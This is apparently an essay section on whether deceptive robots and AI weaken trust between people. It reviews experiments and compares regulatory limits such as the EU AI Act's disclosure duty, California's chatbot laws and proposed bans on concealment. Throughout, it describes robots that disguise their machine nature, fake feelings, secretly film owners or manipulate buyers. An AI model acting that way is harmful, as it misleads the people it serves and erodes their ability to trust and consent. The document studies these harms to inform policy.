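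Players expected others to delegate, so they knew they might be facing ChatGPT. The earlier example of disguised bots assumed that people who are unsure reduce their cooperation in proportion to the chance of facing a machine. In the condition with open delegation, the index was 0.71 for human decisions and 0.63 for ChatGPT's. With a 42% chance of facing ChatGPT, proportional caution would give a score of about 0.68. Players scored 0.71, so they seem to have treated their partners' decisions as if humans had made them.

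This result is evidence against the worry that people will treat strangers worse merely because some of them may be machines. The researchers told players truthfully that their partner might be a person or a machine, which provides a comparison missing from the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. But these players had not yet lost anything through the uncertainty. People who had discovered that a friendly partner was a bot working for a company might be less generous.

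Players who made separate decisions for humans and for ChatGPT also treated the two differently, and most still trusted the human. If distrust of machines spread to people immediately, the difference would probably be smaller. However, every condition involved AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted humans more if nobody had mentioned ChatGPT.

### Mixed groups of people and machines

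Machines can also make it harder for people to show each other that they deserve trust. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (2023) describes an experiment on how people earn trust by sharing and by punishing those who don't share. People earned less trust when they shared with a bot than with a human, and others were less likely to punish them for refusing to share with a bot. Bots also earned less trust than humans by sharing. Communities of humans and bots did worse as a result, although acts involving bots still earned people some trust.

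Machines can weaken trust between people without deceiving anyone. Generosity towards a bot is weaker evidence of good character than generosity towards a person, so people have fewer chances to build a reputation as more of their dealings are with bots.

A later group experiment found no harm from labelling a player as an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one programmed player in each group, and labelled the programmed player on screen as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, although the group as a whole gained half a token.

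The 236 participants in the analysis contributed similar amounts under both labels, and a further test ruled out an average difference of more than five tokens. Their contributions depended mainly on how much the group had given in the previous round. Afterwards each participant played a single prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group, and the AI label again made no detectable difference.

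Players saw only the total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had done. Mutzner and colleagues think this may be why the label didn't matter, and they limit their conclusion to groups of this kind. In the ChatGPT games, by contrast, players knew which decisions the machine was making.

About a third of participants played ten rounds in groups where the programmed player never contributed, and they were not detectably less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma afterward. This is at most weak evidence against the erosion argument, because participants could not have told from the totals which player was contributing nothing. With roughly 40 people for each combination of label and strategy, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the combinations.

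### Suspecting other people of using AI

AI can affect trust between people more directly when one person suspects that another's words come from a machine. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* reports two experiments on smart replies, the short answers that some messaging apps suggest and users can send with a tap. In the first, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) paired people to discuss a policy issue and randomly gave some of them access to smart replies. Participants could not see which of their partner's messages were smart replies. Afterwards, they guessed how often their partner had used them and rated the partner.

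People who suspected their partner of using more smart replies felt less close to the partner and rated them as less cooperative, whatever the partner had really done. Their guesses were only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22). Actual use improved both ratings. A second experiment, with 291 pairs, suggests this was partly because Google's usual suggestions tend to be cheerful. Conversations became gloomier when the app offered negative replies than when it offered positive ones or Google's usual suggestions.

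Because the researchers assigned access at random, they could estimate the effect of actual use. The effect of suspicion is less certain because they could not randomize it. Someone might find a partner cold for other reasons and then conclude that the partner's answers came from a machine. If suspicion itself does the damage, some of the harm falls on people who write every word themselves.

Some people will pay to punish others for using AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) asked people to count emojis in five grids, with a bonus of £1 for getting every answer right. Most could look up a language model's answers, which were always correct. A second group of 491 people in the United Kingdom then each had 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on destroying these bonuses. Every penny spent destroyed five pence of someone's bonus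 and earned the spender nothing.

In some cases the second group saw how many answers a person had looked up, and in others it had only that person's own report. The table shows the average share of the bonus that people destroyed.

| Answers looked up | Observed use | Self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
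| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People destroyed 9.8% of the bonus even when the counter had no access to a language model, so some of this spending had nothing to do with AI. Most of the rest looks like punishment for earning money without effort. It can't be mainly punishment for deception, because it was heaviest for people whose use of the model was visible.

The top row matters more for the erosion argument. People who said they had looked up nothing lost slightly more than people whom others could see had looked up nothing. Niszczota and Grützner think this is because people doubt those who deny taking an available shortcut. If they are right, AI makes an honest person's word less credible, roughly as Sætra fears. But the suspected liar is a human, and the AI counted emojis correctly, so the effect does not come from machine deception.

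The loss was also small, less than two pence of a £1 bonus. It was statistically significant in the direct comparison of observed and self-reported use, but people who reported no use did not lose significantly more than people who had no access to the model. Everyone in the self-report condition had to make a statement, and an explicit denial may arouse more suspicion than silence. People who regularly used language models increased their punishment less steeply as the other person's use rose, so the hostility may fade as more people use these models.

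### From an encounter with a machine to one with a person

A bad experience with robots can change how someone treats a person soon afterwards. In *A Carryover Effect in HRI*, Erel, Carsenti and Zuckerman (2022) compared people whom robots had included in an activity with people they had left out. The method builds on a ball game in which two robots throw mostly to each other. Each participant then met another person, with no robots present. Those left out preferred to be physically closer to that person and were more compliant.

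This spillover from robots made people more compliant with other people. Psychologists already knew that exclusion by humans can make people more eager to please, apparently because they want to restore a sense of belonging. Someone deceived by a robot might also turn to other people for reassurance, but might equally become wary of them. Greater compliance also doesn't necessarily mean greater trust. A person who goes along with a stranger to feel accepted may trust the stranger no more than before, and may be easier to exploit.

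The review chapter *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a task that required them to coordinate. Drivers could build up a pattern of giving way to each other, but steering assistance inhibited this, and the harm persisted after the researchers turned the assistance off.

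The assistance weakened cooperation between people, and the effect continued after the machine was no longer involved. It did this by taking over moments when one driver might have done the other a favour, without deceiving anybody. That is closer to Turkle's worry that people will get out of practice with one another than to Sætra's worry about betrayal.

Yasseri and colleagues conclude that AI neither consistently erodes nor strengthens cooperation. Its effect depends on factors including how people see the machine, what incentives they face and how a group or institution uses it. This agrees with the mixed results of the experiments, but Mutzner and Yasseri also worked on the group study, so the two publications are not independent.

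The review also distinguishes a new social norm from a change in behaviour that carries over to the next encounter. A norm requires shared expectations that people reinforce over many encounters. Sætra's culture of trust consists of such expectations, so even a clear carryover from a deceptive robot to one human stranger would be only a first step towards the damage he predicts.

Some researchers expect habits that people acquire with conversational AI to carry over into their dealings with each other. Gu and others call this "norm leakage" in a 2026 proposal. Yasseri and colleagues point out that the proposal doesn't establish how long such effects last or how far they reach. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, likewise argue that habits formed with language models spread through people's relationships. Neither proposal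 is mainly about deception, and a habit such as abruptness could spread without anyone becoming less trusting.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of Sætra's prediction would need four groups of people who all lose the same amount of money. The first group would lose it because a robot deceived them, and they would find out. The second would lose it through a robot's obvious malfunction, the third by chance while playing with an honest robot, and the fourth by chance without meeting a robot. Everyone would then play a trust game with a stranger who had no connection with the robot or its makers.

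Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of deception from the effect of a failure that caused a loss, and comparing the third and fourth would measure the effect of a robot's presence. A fifth group would be deceived by a human for comparison. If people deceived by a human still trusted the next stranger, it would be surprising if people deceived by a robot did not.

The main practical obstacle is sample size. Suppose 73% of people normally trust a stranger, as in the ChatGPT games. With 24 people in each group, as in the card game with the lamps, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if deception cut that share to about 35%. To detect a fall to 68% with the same reliability, they would need about 1,300 people in each group. Online experiments often reach that size, but giving thousands of people a private session with a physical robot is very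 hard.

Many experimental economists refuse to deceive participants, partly because they fear that deceived participants will distrust later experiments. Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter tested this in 2008 and found that deception affected who came back for a second experiment and, to a lesser extent, how people behaved in it. Those participants had good reason to connect the two experiments, since both were research, whereas a person deceived by a robot has less reason to connect it with a human stranger.

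Sætra is concerned with deception that people meet repeatedly over years. A single laboratory session might provoke anger that soon fades, or miss a slow change in what people expect of each other. Researchers could test his prediction more closely by giving some households deceptive companion robots and others honest ones, then measuring trust in strangers for a year or more, but deceiving people at home for so long would be difficult to justify. A more acceptable design would follow owners of a commercial robot after a journalist or regulator exposed a hidden function, and compare them with owners of similar robots without one. The researchers would need to have measured the owners' trust in strangers before the exposure.

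## Which limits on deceptive design would protect trust

No experiment has yet shown whether deceptive robots make people trust one another less, but governments and manufacturers still have to decide what robots may do. The limits range from a short principle for engineers to a legal duty across the European Union. Most stop only one kind of deception, so a limit can work as intended and still do little for trust between people.

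### The fourth principle of robotics

In 2010, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council helped convene a group that wrote five principles of robotics. The fourth, which Sharkey and Sharkey quote, is that designers should not make robots deceptive in a way that exploits vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be made transparent". In a commentary, the group accepted that a robot may sometimes seem intelligent, as long as its owner can find out what it really is. The group worried that a manufacturer might claim that a robot had needs and then charge an owner who had become attached to it for meeting them.

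The principle rules out full deception, because people who can see that something is a machine won't take it for a person or an animal. It also rules out exploiting a confused resident's affection. But the owner of the camera robot knows it is a machine, and if she is a healthy adult she may not count as vulnerable, so the wording doesn't clearly protect her. In dementia care, applying the principle strictly could do harm, because staff would have to correct a resident who took her robot cat for a real one, even if the correction upset her and she forgot it within the hour.

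The fifth principle, that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, may matter more for trust in strangers. An owner who knows which company deceived her can blame that company rather than people in general.

### Making manufacturers prove that a robot is safe

Sharkey and Sharkey call the fourth principle a step in the right direction but want stronger rules. They would make manufacturers show that a robot does not cause psychological harm or infringe human rights, much as drug companies must show that their drugs are safe. Using robots with babies, young children or vulnerable older people could be illegal until there was convincing evidence of benefit. A quality mark would identify robots that had passed ethical checks. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics has run a pilot for such a mark, with eight principles that include privacy, transparency and well-being,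 and the Sharkeys think the mark could also cover deception.

The default prohibition would cover every kind of deception in sensitive settings, but not in shops or healthy adults' homes. It would also delay useful products. Nobody could ethically collect evidence from long trials of robots that mind babies, so the default would amount to a permanent ban on robot nannies. Trials of robot pets for older people are feasible, and the Sharkeys accept that some of these robots improve their users' well-being.

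A trial of this kind would measure only a robot's effects on its users, so it would miss the harm to everyone else that Sætra predicts. Similarly, a trial of an antibiotic can show that the drug cures the patients who take it without revealing that its widespread use breeds resistant bacteria.

The Sharkeys also propose narrower rules. A law could stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate them, for instance into buying advertised products. Companies would have to disclose any sharing of information a robot collects. Someone would also check advertising claims, such as the claim that the toy robot Cozmo has "real emotions".

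The rule against manipulation would protect users even when they believe nothing false. For example, a man may know that his robot is a machine but buy what it recommends because he can't bear its disappointed face. Companies that sell robots cheaply and make their money from data would bear the cost of the rule, and would probably charge more for the robots. The Sharkeys expect these companies to resist strongly.

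### Disclosure under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes part of the fourth principle binding. Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation postponed several other deadlines in July but left this one unchanged, as the law firm Cobalt notes.

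The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among the systems the duty covers. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the July amendment also exempted machinery that the EU's Machinery Regulation already covers, but the Commission published its list after legislators had adopted the amendment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The duty also applies only to robots that count as AI systems. Simple rule-based devices do not, so a toy cat that purrs whenever someone presses its back may fall outside the law.

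Providers need not disclose what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission would limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Visible mechanical parts make a robot's nature more obvious, and a close resemblance to an animal makes it less so. The Commission's examples of products that need a disclosure include a robot pet that looks and behaves very much like the real animal. Providers also have to consider any children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities who are likely to meet the robot.

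One prominent notice that a system is an AI is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where users are vulnerable or may become attached, as with AI companions. Putting the notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". Systems must also disclose what they are when somebody asks or seems confused about it.

These rules mainly block disguise, which poses the clearest threat to trust in strangers. Disclosure loses some of the extra cooperation that a disguised machine obtains, and too many notices may lead people to ignore them all. The Act does not require disclosure from systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as undercover AI agents.

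The camera robot could comply with this duty by announcing that it is an AI, and still film while its head is turned away. Another part of Article 50 requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, so a shop may not let its robot secretly read customers' moods. But this duty does not bind people who use AI privately at home, so a guest may never learn what the host's robot can detect. For protection against a hidden camera, an owner would have to rely mainly on data protection law and the EU's rules against misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics.

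The guidelines also bear on Danaher's Cyrano question of whose motives a robot's signals serve. The Commission wants AI agents that book tables or negotiate contracts to disclose that they are artificial and which person they are acting for. This would help a restaurant worker who answers a call from a booking assistant. But the examples are all errands, and it is unclear whether a companion robot would have to tell its owner that it was also working for its manufacturer.

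### Manipulation and California's chatbot rules

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts somebody's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Their wording does not exclude robots. The article has applied since February 2025, and the law firm Reed Smith dates its formal enforcement from 2 August 2026.

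Babel and colleagues suggest that the article may already prohibit systems that claim to have emotions, intentions or beliefs, but its requirement of significant harm makes this doubtful for most of them. A robot that told a lonely man it loved him and talked him out of his savings could well break the law. A shop robot that charmed 10,000 customers into each buying a cushion they didn't need probably would not, since no customer loses much. Yet the damage Sætra predicts could come from many such small deceptions.

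California's SB 1001, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that discloses what it is complies with the law. As enacted, SB 1001 covers automated online accounts, so it does not apply to a robot in someone's home.

SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems with a natural language interface that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose this and, by default, repeat it at least every three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break. The definition does not depend on whether the system has a body, so it could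 cover a talking companion robot, but it would not cover a robot seal that only squeaks, because the seal has no natural language interface.

California's reminder for minors comes at a fixed interval, while the European Commission lets the timing depend on the context. Users don't learn from either approach what else the system can do.

### Levels, leaks and transparency ratings

Babel and colleagues' four levels of anthropomorphic deception are meant to make designers justify humanlike features that they might otherwise add by habit. Level 0, which involves no humanlike claims, suits vacuum cleaners and delivery robots. Level 1, which includes reminders that the machine is just a robot, should be the standard for most products. Level 2, in which the robot claims aims of its own, needs a strong reason, such as helping a child to learn. Babel and colleagues would reserve Level 3, in which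 the robot claims to have feelings, for rare emergencies, for example to prevent a suicide.

One sentence can move a machine between levels. A robot vacuum that says "I love to vacuum!" jumps from Level 0 to Level 3, but if it adds that it is joking and can't love anything, it drops to Level 1. In one experiment that Babel and colleagues classify, a NAO robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It had significantly more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system. A designer who keeps to Level 1 may therefore have to accept a less persuasive robot. That is a drawback if the robot is reminding a patient to take medicine, but in a shop it protects the customer.

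Babel and colleagues would require consent at every level, through a conversation about the robot's aims, methods and risks. This fits badly with their own emergency example, because a robot that meets a stranger on a ledge can't first discuss possible scenarios with him. The framework's levels also depend only on what a machine claims about itself. The camera robot could qualify for Level 1 by reminding its owner every hour that it was just a robot, even if it kept filming her.

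Another proposal would make a robot show signs of unease when it lies. In *RoboLeaks* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and colleagues plan an experiment with Furhat, a robot with an expressive animated face. A student tries to work out a hidden colour code in the game Mastermind, and the robot praises the student's efforts even when the guesses are poor. One version of the robot does this calmly, while in another its eyes widen as if in fear, it blinks 50% more often, its voice rises slightly, and it hesitates and repeats words. A third version gives only accurate feedback. Esposito and colleagues predict that people will trust the honest robot most and the calm liar least, but the paper reports no results.

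The cues probably would not protect anyone. They copy human signs of lying, but people detect human lies only slightly better than chance, and Esposito and colleagues acknowledge that most of these signs are unreliable. The robot's nervousness would also be simulated, which is another case of superficial state deception. And because a manufacturer could leave the cues out, a calm robot might be honest or might be designed to lie without showing them.

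Another difficulty with mandatory cues is that a student would learn that praise was false only if he noticed the cue, and then the praise would no longer encourage him. Cues might still suit a game in which spotting the bluff is part of the fun.

The engineering standard IEEE 7001, published in 2022, sets out testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, with separate requirements for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. For users, the lower levels involve documentation and training material, while at higher levels a user can ask the system why it just did something or what it would do in a given situation.

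An owner who asked the camera robot why it had turned its head could learn a good deal from a truthful answer. But she would have to trust the manufacturer that the answer was true, so the requirements for certifiers and investigators may do more to expose concealment. Compliance with the standard is voluntary and takes manufacturers engineering and testing time. The standard also does not stop a robot from looking sad, and a sad face can move people even when its design is well documented.

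### Why a label does not end partial deception

Labelling a robot as a machine can end full deception, but people may still react involuntarily to it even when they know what it is. The children who met the robot Cog kept competing for its attention even after seeing its program. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz once suggested requiring robots to remind users continuously that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that such reminders would prevent attachment and point out that they could spoil the comfort a robot pet gives.

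*Knowledge Isn't Power* describes a problem for informed consent, which requires doctors and researchers to make sure people understand what they are agreeing to. Even people who understand a robot may be unable to act on what they know. In one experiment, participants knew they could stop a dull task whenever they liked, but nearly half obeyed a robot that urged them to continue each time they tried to stop. In another, a robot that adapted its script to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30% longer.

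The obedience experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Some participants said that they obeyed because they thought a robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. They had to know they were dealing with a robot to reason this way, so a more prominent label might have made them more obedient. People also give in to human salespeople whose methods they understand, but nobody concludes that these buyers cannot consent to a sale.

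The paper's comparisons with existing law are more useful. Contract law generally presumes that people who deal face to face can judge whom they are dealing with, which fits robots badly. A bar, by contrast, may have a legal duty to protect customers who drink too much, because it profits from selling them alcohol that weakens their judgement. By analogy, a company that profits from using a friendly robot to make people less cautious would have a duty to protect them, and could not escape it by printing a warning.

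The paper proposes that designers aim to narrow the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, and to avoid undermining users' ability to decide for themselves. Some gap will remain in every social robot, so designers should try to confine it to matters that would have little effect on whether someone agrees to use the robot. A robot that seems to breathe might meet this standard in most homes, but one that seems to keep secrets while uploading every conversation would not.

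This difficulty matters less for trust between people than for consent, because involuntary reactions threaten trust mainly when a company exploits them. Unlike another label, the Sharkeys' proposed ban on using a robot's friendship to manipulate people into buying things directly addresses this exploitation.

### Public education

Sætra concludes that regulation, ethical conduct by producers and public awareness are all necessary. He says self-regulation "seems utopian" because designers have many incentives to deceive. A company that gave up deception would risk losing customers to one that didn't. Sætra wants more regulation but thinks that humanlike features are extremely hard to regulate and that the rules may never be perfect.

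He therefore places some hope in education from both researchers and the media. He argues that if people understood the effects of deceptive robots, they could resist them somewhat better, even in cases of partial deception, and would buy fewer of them. Lower demand would also change the incentives that make self-regulation unlikely to work.

Education costs less than inspecting every robot, and it leaves people free to enjoy robots they understand. It probably works best against false beliefs about what robots can do. It is less likely to change involuntary reactions, and it can't warn people about a hidden camera that nobody has found. A short message may also have little effect, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found when they advised people on how to treat a bot.

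The lesson also has to be specific, because a campaign that taught people to distrust friendly faces would do the damage that Sætra wants to prevent. A better campaign would teach people that a robot's expression is evidence about its design, and that the company behind the robot is responsible for what the robot does.

Demand will fall only for deceptions that people dislike. Many people might avoid a brand after reading about its hidden cameras, but a robot could sell better because it flatters its owner.

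### A general ban, a ban on concealment or case-by-case permission

Lawmakers could combine these measures in several ways, and the main choice is how much deception to forbid in advance. The table applies three policies to some of the standard cases.

| Case | General ban on deception | Ban on concealment only | Case-by-case permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot turns its head away but keeps filming | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden without a very good reason |
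| A phone assistant passes as human | Forbidden | Forbidden if the ban covers hiding that it is a machine | Depends on its purpose |
| A robot seal comforts an adult who knows what it is | Forbidden if simulated feeling counts as deception | Allowed | Allowed |
| A care robot tells Maria that her dead husband will be home soon | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on her earlier wishes and the alternatives |
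| An openly robotic shop assistant acts hurt when a customer hesitates | Forbidden if simulated feeling counts as deception | Allowed | Depends on what it is selling and to whom |

A general ban is appealingly simple, but it needs a definition of deception, and researchers don't agree on one. Under Babel and colleagues' definition, even a humanlike robot that says it is just a machine is deceptive. *Knowledge Isn't Power* holds that all social robots mislead people to some extent, so a ban on that basis would abolish them. People with dementia would lose robot pets that calm them, and teachers would lose robots that engage autistic children. The ban would also remove many robots that are obviously machines, though there is no good evidence that these harm trust between people. A narrower ban on false statements would be easier to apply, but it would still rule out the lie to Maria.

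Banning only concealment follows Danaher's view that hidden capacities are the worst kind of deception, and it fits what people said about the robot that secretly filmed a holiday guest. An inspector can check whether a robot records while appearing not to, without deciding whether it has feelings. Honest manufacturers would give up little except some game designs in which a robot hides how fast it can move.

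Such a ban would cover Sætra's example of a robot that pretends to ponder, because the robot hides a capacity, but few people would want to prosecute its designer. The law would need to list the facts that a robot may not hide, such as whether it is a machine, when it records, where the recordings go and who controls it. People need these facts to protect themselves and to blame the right party afterwards.

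Enforcement is harder, because victims rarely notice concealment. Suppose a hypothetical company sells 100,000 robots and earns €20 a year from each one's secret recordings, or €6 million over three years. If the scheme has a 5% chance of being exposed, the fine must exceed €120 million to make it unprofitable on average, leaving aside damage to the company's reputation. If inspections raise that chance to 50%, a fine above €12 million is enough. A ban on concealment therefore needs inspectors or independent testers as well as penalties.

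This limit would still not cover some serious cases, including Andy's feeling that his robot doll was watching over him, the lie to Maria, and the hurt-looking shop assistant, which might not be hiding anything. The doll and the lie should be reviewed before a robot enters a care home, while a rule against exploiting attachment for sales would cover the shop assistant.

Case-by-case permission suits the sensitive uses that worry the Sharkeys because it can take account of what each deception is for and who bears the risk. But it would be slow and expensive for every talking toy and hotel robot, and large manufacturers could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Reviewers might also approve many deceptions that each looked harmless but together made robots' reassurances worthless. To avoid this, they would have to judge the practice as a whole. A care home that wanted its robot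 to tell comforting lies would need to say how often it expected the robot to lie, whether residents had agreed while they still could, and how relatives would get truthful answers from the same machine.

On present evidence, the best combination is to require disclosure wherever people could mistake a machine for a human, ban concealment of the listed facts everywhere, and review other deception only in sensitive uses. A rule against exploiting attachment for sales would address much of the harm that partial deception can do outside those uses. These rules would leave most simulated feeling legal. If researchers later found that sad faces on robots that are obviously machines made people less responsive to each other, lawmakers would have a reason to restrict the faces too.
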